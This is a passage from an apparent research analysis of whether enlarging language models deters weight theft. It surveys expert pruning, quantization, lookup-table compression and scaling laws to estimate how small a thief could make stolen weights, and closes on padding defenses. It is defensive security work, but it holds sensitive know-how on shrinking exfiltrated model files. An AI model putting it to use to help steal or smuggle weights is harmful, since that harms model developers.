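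Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is among the largest models whose weights anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) described in July as the world's largest open-weights model. The model uses about 104 billion parameters, or 3.7% of the total, for each token, and its file takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, according to a Chinese news report by 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A dense model with 104 billion parameters would need about as much computation per token, but its file would take up only 208 gigabytes. Other large models have similar proportions, such as Mistral Large 4, which uses 49 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for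 each token, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

Developers already enlarge models by adding experts. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, while the number of active parameters stayed at 33 billion. If each expert consists of the usual three matrices, the 64 extra experts per layer account for about 170 billion of the model's 688 billion parameters. The developers wanted more capacity, but someone could also add experts just to make the file larger.

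### MoE models at low precision

The first results at this scale came from *QMoE* (2023), which compressed SwitchTransformer-c2048, a Google model with 1.6 trillion parameters, to less than 1 bit per parameter. This made the file almost 20 times smaller, from 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter to about 160 gigabytes. Few large and accurate MoE models were public at the time, and this one was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a modern assistant would handle long reasoning or programming after similar compression.

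Later models have lost more at low precision. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that Mixtral 8x7B shrank from 96.8 gigabytes to 19.3 at 3 bits per expert weight, while its average score on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 72.7 to 70.9. At 2 bits, it took up 13.1 gigabytes and averaged 58.7. Giving more bits to the more important experts and fewer to the rest raised the average to 62.6 at the same size.

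Compression lowers scores on harder tests first. In *ProQuant* (2026), three existing methods were each used to compress one model to 2.5 bits per expert weight. Its GSM8K score stayed above 93, down from 96.4, but its score on the harder MATH-500 fell from 95.4 to between 40 and 52, and its score on a test of tool use fell by half. None of this suggests that an expert's weights tolerate much coarser rounding than a dense model's.

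### Deleting whole experts

Mixture-of-experts and dense models differ mainly in how they can be pruned. Deleting whole experts removes the need to record the positions of scattered weights, because one bit per expert is enough to record which remain. The router then selects from the remaining experts.

The best-known method is REAP, which Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, tested on models with up to a trillion parameters. It runs calibration text through the model and gives each expert the score

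score = average of g × ‖f(x)‖

where ‖f(x)‖ is the size of the expert's output and the average covers only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. An expert that handles one token in ten thousand can therefore keep its place if it has a large effect on that token. REAP deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer and does no retraining.

The averaging matters a great deal. Lasby and colleagues tested Kimi-K2, an earlier Moonshot model, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model fixes real faults in software projects over many steps. The full model scored 55.4%. It scored zero after they deleted the least-used quarter of its experts, and 58.0% after they used REAP to delete the same number.

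The table shows REAP's results on Kimi-K2, which has 1,026 billion parameters and 384 experts per layer. Removing half the experts removes nearly half the parameters.

| Test | Original | 25% of experts removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming tasks | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Tool use, all tasks | 66.6 | 63.5 | 56.4 |
| Tool use over several turns | 35.5 | 26.3 | 16.4 |
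| Multiple-choice average | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

Kimi-K2 still repaired software as well after losing half of its experts. No dense model in the pruning experiments came close to this. Llama-3.1-8B did little better than guessing after Xu and colleagues deleted half of its channels. The mixture-of-experts models' other losses were considerable, especially in tool use over several turns, although Qwen3-Coder-480B barely declined on that test (from 38.0 to 37.1).

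The programming scores partly reflect the calibration data. For the largest models, that data included programming exercises, tool calls and records of software repairs, about 12,000 samples of up to 16,384 tokens each. The model processes these tokens, at most 200 million, only once, so Greenblatt's objection to the computing time of distillation hardly applies here.

For Kimi-K2.5, a later version with the same number of active parameters, it's possible to compare pruning with quantization at similar file sizes. Moonshot released this model with 4-bit experts, in a file of 595 gigabytes. Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026), in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, compressed it in three ways:

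- They removed half of the experts with REAP and left the rest at 4 bits.
- They kept all the experts and stored them at 2 bits with *GSQ* (2026), which learns the best grid level for each weight.
- They removed half of the weights inside every expert, in a regular pattern, and kept the others at 4 bits. This is their own method, MoESQ.

The averages cover six tests of knowledge, common sense and grade-school mathematics. The file sizes are estimates that assume no change to the parts outside the experts.

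| Version of Kimi-K2.5 | Bits per expert weight | File size | Average | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 4-bit | 4.50 | 595 GB | 82.4 | 100% |
| REAP, half of the experts | 2.25 | about 310 GB | 80.8 | 98.0% |
| GSQ, 2-bit | 2.13 | about 295 GB | 77.7 | 94.2% |
| MoESQ, half of the weights | 2.75 | about 375 GB | 79.2 | 96.1% |

In this comparison, removing whole experts preserved more ability than quantizing to 2 bits, whereas in dense models quantization preserved more than pruning at the same size. But these tests are fairly easy. MoESQ's scores fell from 95.7 to 84.7 on competition mathematics and from 89.5 to 76.5 on graduate-level science questions, so the other two versions may also have lost more ability than their averages suggest.

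A thief could remove half of the experts and store the rest at 2.13 bits per weight, which would come to just over 1 bit per original expert weight and shrink the file to roughly 160 gigabytes. How much performance the model would lose is hard to predict. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found that results for separate methods do not fully predict the effect of combining them. In that benchmark, removing a quarter of the experts did the most damage, ahead of quantization.

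### Merging and sharing

Merging, which averages several experts into one, usually works worse than discarding some experts outright. Suppose the router mixes two experts 90:10 for one token and 10:90 for another. A merged expert has one fixed mixture, perhaps 50:50, and is wrong both times. Lasby and colleagues showed that combining experts and their gates in this way always causes some error unless the experts are identical or the router always mixes them in the same proportions.

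REAM, a newer method, avoids adding up the gates, but it did no better in practice. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) describes how the web-hosting company Hostinger compared REAM with REAP on five of the company's own tasks, using real customer conversations as calibration data. With a quarter of its experts removed, Qwen3-30B kept 93.6% of its quality on writing tasks under REAP and 62.5% under REAM. With half removed, it kept 70.3% and 51.8%.

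Even with closely matched calibration data, removing half of the experts seriously harmed writing, while classification and similar tasks kept 99.1% of their quality with REAP. Most of the damage to one task, writing email templates, came from broken formats and answers that never ended. A thief could probably fix some of that with recovery training, since teaching a model to produce valid output doesn't require the original model.

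*MoBE* (Chen, Ha and colleagues, 2025) shares parts of the experts instead of merging them. It splits each expert matrix into a small matrix specific to that expert and a larger one built from patterns common to the whole layer. This removed 24% to 30% of the parameters of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, and accuracy fell by 1% to 2%. The experts in these models evidently share some structure, but the saving is modest. A method like this should be able to remove much more from a model padded with near-copies of existing experts.

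### Redundant, or merely unused?

If a model's test score stays the same after half of its experts are removed, the missing experts may have duplicated what others do, or the test may never have needed them. A thief can leave out duplicated experts without losing any abilities, so they give the developer no protection. But a thief who leaves out experts that the test didn't need loses whatever abilities those experts hold, and has to steal them too to get the full model.

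Changing the calibration data can show which explanation applies. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on general web text instead of programming examples, the experts needed for programming looked expendable. The compressed models' ability to write code collapsed, and several scored 0%.

The clearest test involves languages. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) reports the results of using REAP on four MoE models with 26 to 35 billion parameters. The researchers calibrated on English, Lithuanian or a mixture, then asked the same 900 reading questions in both languages. With English calibration and a quarter of the experts removed, the median loss was 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. One pruned version of Qwen3-30B still answered 93.3% of the English questions correctly, but its Lithuanian score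 fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, slightly worse than guessing.

Yet English and Lithuanian calibration kept 90% to 94% of the same experts. In the last layers, the router sent 55% to 72% of its selections for Lithuanian text to eight experts, compared with 19% to 39% for English. English calibration deleted some of the experts that Lithuanian relied on most. Calibrating on Lithuanian avoided most of the loss and did not significantly harm English comprehension.

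So both explanations are partly right. When REAP removed 25% of the experts, most of those it removed were unnecessary for either language, but a few were needed for Lithuanian and not for English. At 50%, fewer of the removed experts were dispensable, and even the models calibrated on Lithuanian lost 6 to 15 points in Lithuanian. Earlier studies that Rasymas and Kvedaras review found that English calibration worked better for widely spoken languages, so Lithuanian may be close to a worst case.

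This problem is manageable for a thief. Someone who wants a programming model can calibrate on programming text and doesn't need to preserve the model's Lithuanian. But the thief has to choose what to keep before the theft, because deleted experts are left behind. A thief who wants everything the model can do needs calibration text that covers all its abilities, including some that the developer may never have advertised.

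Accuracy also falls steadily as more experts are removed, with no sign that a large share of them is useless. *DPMA* (2026) tested four MoE models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. For the model that held up best under REAP, average accuracy was 71.0% with a quarter of the experts removed, 61.4% with half removed and 42.8% with three quarters removed. DPMA, which learns a combination of operations for each model, beat the best earlier method by up to 6.7 points at three quarters, but this is far from enough to make the loss of most experts harmless.

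### Lookup tables

Some newer models contain parameters that are even cheaper to use than experts. DeepSeek's Engram design, the subject of *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), adds large tables of stored numbers to an MoE model. For each token, it works as follows:

1. The model takes the last two, three and four tokens of the text.
2. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning text into a number, converts each of these short phrases into row numbers. Each phrase gets several rows in different tables, because unrelated phrases sometimes land on the same row.
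3. The model reads those rows and joins them together.
4. A gate, which depends on the context, scales the result before the model adds it to its other calculations. If the rows don't fit the context, the gate is close to zero.

Enlarging a table doesn't increase how much the model reads from it per token. The Engram-40B model has 18.5 billion parameters in its tables and the same computation budget as the smaller Engram-27B.

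DeepSeek has since used the design in a full-scale model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail. The model's tables have 768 million rows of 256 numbers each, or about 197 billion parameters. For each token, the model reads only 48 rows (12,288 numbers). The tables take up 203 gigabytes of a 510-gigabyte file.

Chen and colleagues set all of these parameters to zero to measure what they do. They also compressed the parameters, without retraining, using the same type of code as *QTIP*. PopQA contains questions about obscure people and works, TriviaQA contains questions about better-known facts, and CMMLU is a Chinese exam covering many subjects.

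| Bits per table parameter | Size of the tables | PopQA | TriviaQA | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.25 (original) | 203 GB | 52.4 | 82.8 | 89.5 |
| 3.19 | 78 GB | 52.2 | 82.9 | 89.5 |
| 2.13 | 52 GB | 51.5 | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| 1.06 | 26 GB | 48.5 | 82.9 | 88.8 |
| All set to zero | 0 | 15.6 | 68.4 | 81.4 |

At about 1 bit per weight, where dense models usually fail without retraining, the tables still worked almost perfectly for everything except obscure facts. This is because the model tolerates large errors in the tables, not because their rows contain simple patterns. The rows look like random numbers, and the squared error at 1 bit was 27%, close to the theoretical minimum of 25%.

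Chen and colleagues also introduced GateRQ, a method that reads an average of 1.5 bits per parameter and loses only about a point on PopQA. The 1.5-bit figure counts what the model reads for each lookup. The stored tables need 2.13 bits per parameter, which is the relevant figure for estimating the size of a stolen file.

The rows that the model rarely reads matter more than their use suggests, which is a reason not to drop them to save space. In a sample of 115 million tokens of mostly English text, half of the rows for two-token phrases never appeared. On PopQA questions, those rows accounted for 14% of two-token lookups in the first of the two table layers, but 23% of the estimated importance. Rows that appeared more than a thousand times in the sample accounted for 32% of the lookups but only 4% of the importance. Rare names get larger gates than common phrases such as "who is".

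"Importance" here estimates how much harm a rounding error in a row would do, so it is only indirect evidence about deleting rows. The losses from compression support the same conclusion, though. At 1.06 bits, accuracy fell by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of PopQA subjects and by 1.5 points on the most popular quarter.

### Cheap to add and cheap to discard

Lookup-table parameters are the easiest to add and also the easiest to discard. They make up 40% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's file, but compressing them alone to 1.06 bits per parameter would reduce their share to 8%. A thief who didn't need obscure facts might leave the tables out altogether. When Chen and colleagues set the tables to zero, they tested only knowledge, so the effect on programming or mathematics is unknown. Tables that a developer enlarged purely for size would probably be even less of an obstacle. Beyond some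 point, training would never update many of the added rows, and a thief could replace those with zeros.

The effect of adding experts is less certain. Suppose a developer doubles the number of experts per layer from 192 to 384, and a thief can then remove half of them with little loss. If the original model could not have lost any of its 192 experts, the thief has undone the inflation, and the net size gain G is about 1. If the original could also have lost half, the enlarged model is still twice as large after pruning, and G is about 2. The pruning studies each start from a finished model, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth. An experiment would have to prune both the original model and its enlarged version.

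Weak evidence suggests that the gain would be below 2. Removing half of the experts with REAP lowered programming scores by an average of 6.9% on the smaller models that Lasby and colleagues tested, but by only 1.2% on Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B. Those two have more experts per layer than the others, but they also differ in their training and in the text used for calibration, so the number of experts may not be the cause.

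Undoing a tenfold inflation would mean removing about nine in ten experts, and the models in *DPMA* lost much of their accuracy when only three quarters of their experts were removed. But their developers had trained those experts to be useful. Experts that a developer added without giving them anything new to learn might be much easier to remove.

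## Do models become easier to compress as they grow?

A model with ten times as many parameters has a compressed file ten times as large only if b, the number of bits per parameter, stays the same. Several studies have found that larger models tolerate compression better, which suggests that b falls as models grow, but a November 2026 paper found that larger models are worse at compensating for damage. How either finding applies to a deliberately inflated model depends on how much text the models in each study were trained on.

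### More parameters, more data or a different model

Suppose a developer starts with a trillion-parameter model trained in Chinchilla proportions. It can enlarge the model tenfold with or without adding training text:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 20 |
| Enlarged, same data | 10 trillion | 20 trillion | 2 |
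| Enlarged, ten times the data | 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 20 |

Inflating a model only to make its file bigger requires no extra data, so it takes the model from 20 training tokens per parameter to 2. Developers who want a more capable model usually add data too, which gives the new parameters more to learn. We can therefore infer little about inflation from models that grew along with their data.

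Comparisons between unrelated models are even weaker evidence about the effect of size. In *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), the largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, lost up to 57.4% of its accuracy at 8 bits, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B kept nearly all of theirs. But GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, it used a different quantization format, and its calibration text may have been only in English. Any of these could explain the difference.

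Among public models, the Pythia family comes closest to deliberate inflation. All the models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. The 70-million-parameter model had about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12-billion-parameter model had 25, so the largest is in effect the smallest with 170 times as many parameters.

### Larger models usually lose less

The idea that large models compress well goes back at least to *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020), in which researchers trained versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, at several sizes. With the same training budget, a heavily compressed large model was more accurate than a lightly compressed small one.

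Newer models show a similar pattern. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that going from 8 to 4 bits lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy only from 73.08% to 72.67%, but lowered Qwen2.5-0.5B's from 21.31% to 12.77%. Several models with 14 billion parameters lost 3% to 5% of their accuracy.

Ayadi and colleagues measured how much quantization changed the predictions of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. At 4 bits the change was small at every size. At 3 bits it was larger, but it decreased with model size. Llama-3-70B was about as accurate at 3 bits as at 4. Pruning followed the same pattern. With half of their weights removed, larger models performed much better than smaller ones.

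However, losing less at the same precision doesn't make the file smaller. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-0.5B. To match the file size of the smaller model at 8 bits per parameter, it would have to use only an eighth of a bit per parameter, far below the 4 bits in the test.

Ayadi and colleagues also compared models by file size, which is closer to what matters for theft. For a given file size, a larger model at 4 bits was more accurate than a smaller one at 8 or 16 bits. Below 4 bits, the advantage reversed. A model with 16 billion parameters at 2 bits would typically be less accurate than one with 8 billion at 4 bits, although the files are the same size. A thief using these methods would therefore need a larger file to get the same accuracy from the larger model, so the net size gain G would be above 1. But most of these methods involve no further training, and recovery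 training could change the result.

Ayadi and colleagues' other main finding concerns how well a model's uncertainty separates its wrong answers from its right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score peaked at moderate sizes and fell for Llama-3-70B. Quantization can't have caused the drop, because the uncompressed 70B model already scored only 0.503 on ordinary trivia questions, compared with 0.715 for the uncompressed 8B model. At 2 bits, the score improved as models grew.

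The choice of test can also affect whether a larger model loses less from compression. In Tseng and colleagues' 2-bit versions of Llama 3.1, the 70B model lost fewer points than the 8B model on multiple-choice tests, but its perplexity rose by 37%, compared with 17% for the 8B model.

### Small weight errors in large models

Brown and colleagues measured how far compression moved the weights of Pythia and Llama 3 models from their original values. Among the Pythia models, this error gradually fell as the models grew, at a given number of bits per parameter. It fell sharply between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, and the 70B model's error stayed very low down to 0.1 bits per parameter. They suggested that it might be possible to compress the 70B model by a factor of 160.

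If that were true in general, inflation would be nearly useless. At 0.1 bits per parameter, Llama-3-70B would fit in under a gigabyte, slightly less space than the 8B model needs at 1 bit. But the suggestion is based only on the weights, without tests of the compressed model.

They report error as the mean squared difference between the original and compressed weights. They found the trend surprising because this measure doesn't depend on the number of parameters. But it does depend on the magnitude of the weights, and they mention no adjustment for that.

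Suppose one model's weights are typically about 0.04 in size and another's are about 0.01. Setting every weight to zero gives a mean squared error of 0.0016 in the first model and 0.0001 in the second. For random-looking weights, the best possible 2-bit code has an error of 6.25% of the mean squared weight, or 0.0001 for the first model. By this measure, setting all of the second model's weights to zero is no worse than compressing the first model to 2 bits per weight.

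Larger models may well have smaller weights. Each output of a layer is a sum over all its inputs, so a wider layer needs smaller weights to keep its outputs at the same scale. A common rule for setting the initial weights makes their average square inversely proportional to the layer's width. Pythia's layers are 512 numbers wide in the 70-million-parameter model and 5,120 in the largest. Under this rule, the squared error in the largest model would be a tenth of that in the 70-million-parameter model even if both were equally compressible.

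That could explain much of the gradual trend in Pythia, but probably not the sharp fall in Llama 3. The 70B model's layers are only twice as wide as the 8B model's, so the rule predicts half the error. Training also changes the size of the weights, so separating the two explanations requires a measurement. Dividing each error by the model's average squared weight would be enough.

Tests of performance give little support for compression to 0.1 bits. The 70B model's perplexity rose 37% at 2 bits, which is 20 times as much data, even with a more careful method. Brown and colleagues also retrained three compressed Pythia models on 150,000 samples of web text each, but they describe the trend as less clear for the larger two. The 0.1-bit figure is therefore a hypothesis about one model and a poor basis for estimating how small a stolen file could be.

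### Tokens per parameter

Two papers from 2024 proposed that how easily a model compresses depends on how much text it was trained on per parameter. The more a model has learned, the more information its weights have to hold, and the more rounding them harms the model.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained hundreds of small models and quantized some of them afterwards with GPTQ. Those models had 30 million to 220 million parameters and trained on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens. The loss that quantization added fitted this formula:

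added loss = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−b / 0.59)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, b is bits per parameter and C is a constant. Removing one bit per parameter multiplies the added loss by about 5.4. The added loss also rises with more training data and falls with more parameters. At low precision, it can rise so fast that training on more text eventually makes the quantized model worse.

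The formula gives opposite answers for the two ways of enlarging a model. The table shows what happens when a model that starts at 4 bits grows tenfold. The third column gives the precision at which the enlarged model has the same added loss as the original.

| Change | Added loss at 4 bits | Bits for the same added loss | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters, same data | 0.45 times the original's | 3.5 | 8.8 |
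| Ten times the parameters and the data | 1.46 times the original's | 4.2 | 10.6 |

With the same data, the enlarged model becomes easier to compress, but only by about half a bit per parameter, so it keeps most of its size advantage.

This comparison allows both models the same *added* loss. The enlarged model would probably start with a slightly lower loss, so a thief who wanted only the original's performance could compress it further. Suppose compressing the original to 4 bits raises its loss by 0.05 nats, and the enlarged model's loss starts 0.05 nats lower. The enlarged model's loss can then rise by 0.10 nats, which saves another 0.4 bits and brings G down to 7.8.

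Kumar and colleagues warn that their fitted constants are unlikely to carry over to other models, so these numbers give only the rough size of the effect. The increase in difficulty when data grows too is especially uncertain because it comes entirely from the gap between the two exponents, 0.51 and 0.34, which they describe as similar. If the exponents were equal, enlarging the model and its data together would leave the added loss unchanged.

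The 2-bit Llama models also fit the formula badly. Meta trained the 8B and 70B versions on roughly the same amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens, so the 70B model's loss should have risen about half as much as the 8B model's. Instead, it rose about twice as much, by 0.31 nats compared with 0.16. The formula may break down at 2 bits, where the damage is much greater, and memorized test text may distort the comparison. But the formula is unreliable for large models at very low precision.

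The other paper, *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024), is based on more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. Models with little training for their size lost less performance at low precision. The paper extrapolates this result to models trained on 100 trillion tokens and suggests that low-bit quantization may not remain useful for them. By the same reasoning, a model inflated to 2 training tokens per parameter should be unusually easy to quantize.

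*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) disputes this account of training data. The learning rate sets the size of each update to the weights, and developers normally reduce it toward the end of training. In openly released models, the damage from quantization rose abruptly as the learning rate fell, regardless of how much text the model had seen. An early checkpoint has seen less text, but its learning rate is also still high, so the two effects are easy to confuse. The paper concludes that learning-rate settings account for most of the effect that earlier work attributed to data.

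Kumar and colleagues had tested one alternative schedule for reducing the learning rate, on their 30-million-parameter model, and still found the effect of data, which is reassuring but limited evidence. The dispute also matters less for inflation, because inflation adds parameters without changing the amount of data. It would matter if the developer also changed the learning rate, and larger models usually train at lower learning rates.

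### Complexity and size

A different theory uses the shape of a model's loss around its trained weights to predict how many bits the model needs. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that many changes to a neural network's weights barely affect what it does. If two weights always act together as a product, for example, doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. The more such changes a model allows, the less precisely its weights need to be stored.

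They measure a model's complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the set of nearly equivalent weights shrinks as one demands a loss closer to the original. The approximate number of bits per parameter is

b = (λ / N) × log₂(1 / ε)

where ε is the increase in loss that the user accepts. If every direction in the space of weights matters, λ is N/2. With ε = 1/256, the logarithm is 8 and the model needs 4 bits per parameter. If half of the directions have no effect at all, λ falls to N/4 and b falls to 2.

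Putting this into the formula for the net size gain cancels the number of parameters:

G = λ after / λ before

G is 1 if inflation leaves the model's complexity unchanged, however many parameters the developer added, and 10 if complexity grows tenfold. This agrees with the argument from description length that the information in the model matters, not the number of weights.

To test the theory, Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to fewer and fewer levels until the loss rose by 0.5 nats. As each model trained, its estimated λ rose and it needed more levels. The relationship between λ and the number of levels was nearly linear for much of training. Low-rank factorization also mostly became harder with training, although the trend flattened late on for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

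These results come from tracking each model through training, so they do not show how λ changes when a developer adds parameters. The objection about learning rates may also apply, because checkpoints from different stages differ in more than the amount of training text. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of λ may be systematically wrong. A direct test would compare λ in an original model and in an inflated version trained on the same text.

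A thief might not be able to exploit even a tenfold fall in b. The formula describes how much precision the weights need in principle, but simple rounding can't go below 1 bit per weight. Requential coding shows an even larger gap between what is possible in principle and what a thief could do. Qiu and colleagues used it to get shorter codes from larger models at equal loss, but they needed a record of the whole training run.

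### Counting effective parameters

Frantar and colleagues found a simple law for models that use compressed weights from the start of training. It is the Chinchilla formula with N replaced by N × eff(C):

loss = E + A / (N × eff(C))^α + B / D^β

The factor eff(C) measures how much a compressed parameter is worth relative to an uncompressed one, and it depends only on the compression format C. It is 0.923 for 4-bit weights, 0.466 for 1-bit weights, and 0.622 when three quarters of the weights are set to zero. The factors for two of these formats barely changed when Frantar and colleagues doubled the training data, which supports treating the factor as a constant.

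Under this law, storing a model in a given format has the same effect as removing a fixed fraction of its parameters, whatever its size. Removing that fraction raises the loss less in a larger model because the loss curve is flatter there. With the original Chinchilla value of α = 0.34, making a model ten times larger reduces the added loss to 46% of its previous value. Kumar and colleagues' formula gives almost exactly the same figure for a model enlarged on the same data. Compression can therefore harm a larger model less even if each of its parameters is just as useful.

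The law can also be used to compare files that give the same loss. Suppose the original model has a trillion parameters, the enlarged models train on the same text, and the thief wants the original's performance at 4 bits.

| Model | Precision | Effective parameters | File |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 4 bits | 923 billion | 500 GB |
| 2 trillion parameters | 1 bit | 932 billion | 250 GB |
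| 10 trillion parameters | 1 bit | 4.66 trillion | 1.25 TB |

The 2-trillion-parameter model matches the original in half the space, so doubling the parameters gives a G of 0.5 and makes the model easier to steal. With ten times the parameters, the model at 1 bit per weight takes up 2.5 times as much space as the original, but it's much better than the thief needs, so G is at most 2.5. G would be lower if the weights could be compressed below 1 bit, which Frantar and colleagues did not test.

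This is much worse for the defender than the 8.8 from Kumar and colleagues' formula. The main difference is that Kumar and colleagues rounded finished models, while Frantar and colleagues' models had all of training to adapt to low precision. A thief can't repeat the whole training run cheaply, and someone who could afford it would have much less reason to steal the weights. But recovery training falls between these two methods, so a thief with a large training budget could probably reduce G to well below 8.8.

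### Why larger models may be more brittle

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied what happens inside a model after compression damages part of it. They used a simple task in which the model completes a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The correct next word is "Mary", not "John". The model does this largely through attention heads, small units that copy information from earlier in the text. Some of these, called retrieval heads, raise the score of the correct name.

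Damaging the retrieval heads lowers that score directly, but other parts of the model can make up for some of the loss. Gupta and colleagues separated the two effects:

harm to the output = direct damage − repair

They measured both in logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. In the main experiment, they switched off enough retrieval heads in each of six Pythia models to cause about 0.8 logits of direct damage. A negative figure means the rest of the model more than made up for the damage.

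| Pythia model | Direct damage | Harm to the output | Share reaching the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −28% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, while the larger ones repaired less than half. The share repaired fell abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

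The researchers then rounded the retrieval heads to 4 bits instead of switching them off, aiming for about 0.5 logits of damage. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410-million-parameter model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. In OPT, an older family of models from Meta, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

Part of the explanation involves heads that counteract the retrieval heads by lowering the score of the name the model is about to predict. In the 410-million-parameter model, they normally subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the right name's lead over the wrong one. When the retrieval heads weaken, these heads subtract less, which restores much of the lost score. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they normally subtract only 0.2 logits, so subtracting less can restore little. Gupta and colleagues suggest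 that smaller models overshoot the right answer in their middle layers and then correct for it, while larger models need less correction.

Other attention heads also increase their contribution after the damage. In the smallest model, this offset about 80% of the damage remaining after the suppressing heads had reduced their effect, but in the largest it offset only 9%. Backup heads still helped in the largest model, where the harm grew by a further 0.3 logits when the researchers prevented selected heads from adjusting.

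Pruning gave a less consistent result. Gupta and colleagues removed half of the attention heads in each model. When the removed heads included many of the most important retrieval heads, larger models repaired less of the damage. When they chose the heads at random, the amount of repair showed no steady trend with model size.

These findings are consistent with the evidence that larger models lose less overall. Gupta and colleagues gave models of different sizes roughly the same amount of damage, whereas most compression studies give them the same number of bits. Suppose rounding to 3 bits causes 1 unit of damage in a small model, of which 55% reaches the output, and 0.4 units in a large one, of which 91% does. The large model repairs a smaller share of its damage, but less damage reaches its output (0.36 units compared with 0.55). In the experiments, rounding 40 heads of the 1.4-billion-parameter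 Pythia model and 170 heads of the 2.8-billion-parameter one to 4 bits did not cause enough damage to reach the target.

Their experiment also covers only one very easy task. The undamaged models gave the right name a lead of about 4 logits and chose it at least 99% of the time, so losing half a logit would rarely change the answer. The experiment lowered the precision of only the retrieval heads, while a thief would compress the whole model.

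Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* that when a whole model is compressed, the error each layer adds tends to oppose the error it receives from earlier layers, so damage builds up more slowly. Models with random weights accumulate errors much faster, so training evidently creates this protection. An inflated model trained on only 2 tokens per parameter might have less of it, but nobody has tested that.

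The brittleness of large models matters most to a thief when a specific ability depends on a few components. Measures such as average loss already include both the damage from compression and the model's ability to compensate for it, so estimates based on them need no extra penalty. But an average can hide a severe loss in one skill. If an inflated model is less able to compensate for damaged components, a thief might have to keep some of them at higher precision. That would add little to the file size if the thief knew which components to protect, but could add much more if the only safe option was to store the whole model at higher precision.

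## Can a model be made to resist compression?

The developers of the models in these experiments were not trying to prevent compression. A developer inflating a model for security could add padding that is hard to find, or train the model so that it needs its extra parameters. Brown and colleagues believed they were the first to study making weights harder to compress as a defense against theft. Most of the relevant evidence therefore comes from work with other aims, such as enlarging trained models or attacking people who quantize them.

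### Padding

The simplest way to pad a model is to add neurons that do nothing. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. If an added neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can be random numbers without changing the model's output. These neurons make the file larger, but a thief can easily spot them and leave them out.

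Copies of existing neurons are slightly less obvious. Suppose a neuron receives inputs of 2 and 5, and its function leaves positive numbers unchanged. A developer can replace it with two copies and halve the outgoing weight:

| | Incoming weights | Result | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 and 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| First copy | 0.5 and 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
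| Second copy | 0.5 and 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Together the copies contribute 1.6, as the original did, and they match it for all other inputs too. The layer now has six weights instead of three. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) gives the general rule, from a method called Net2Net, which is to divide the outgoing weights by the number of copies. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) used it to start training a large language model from a smaller one.

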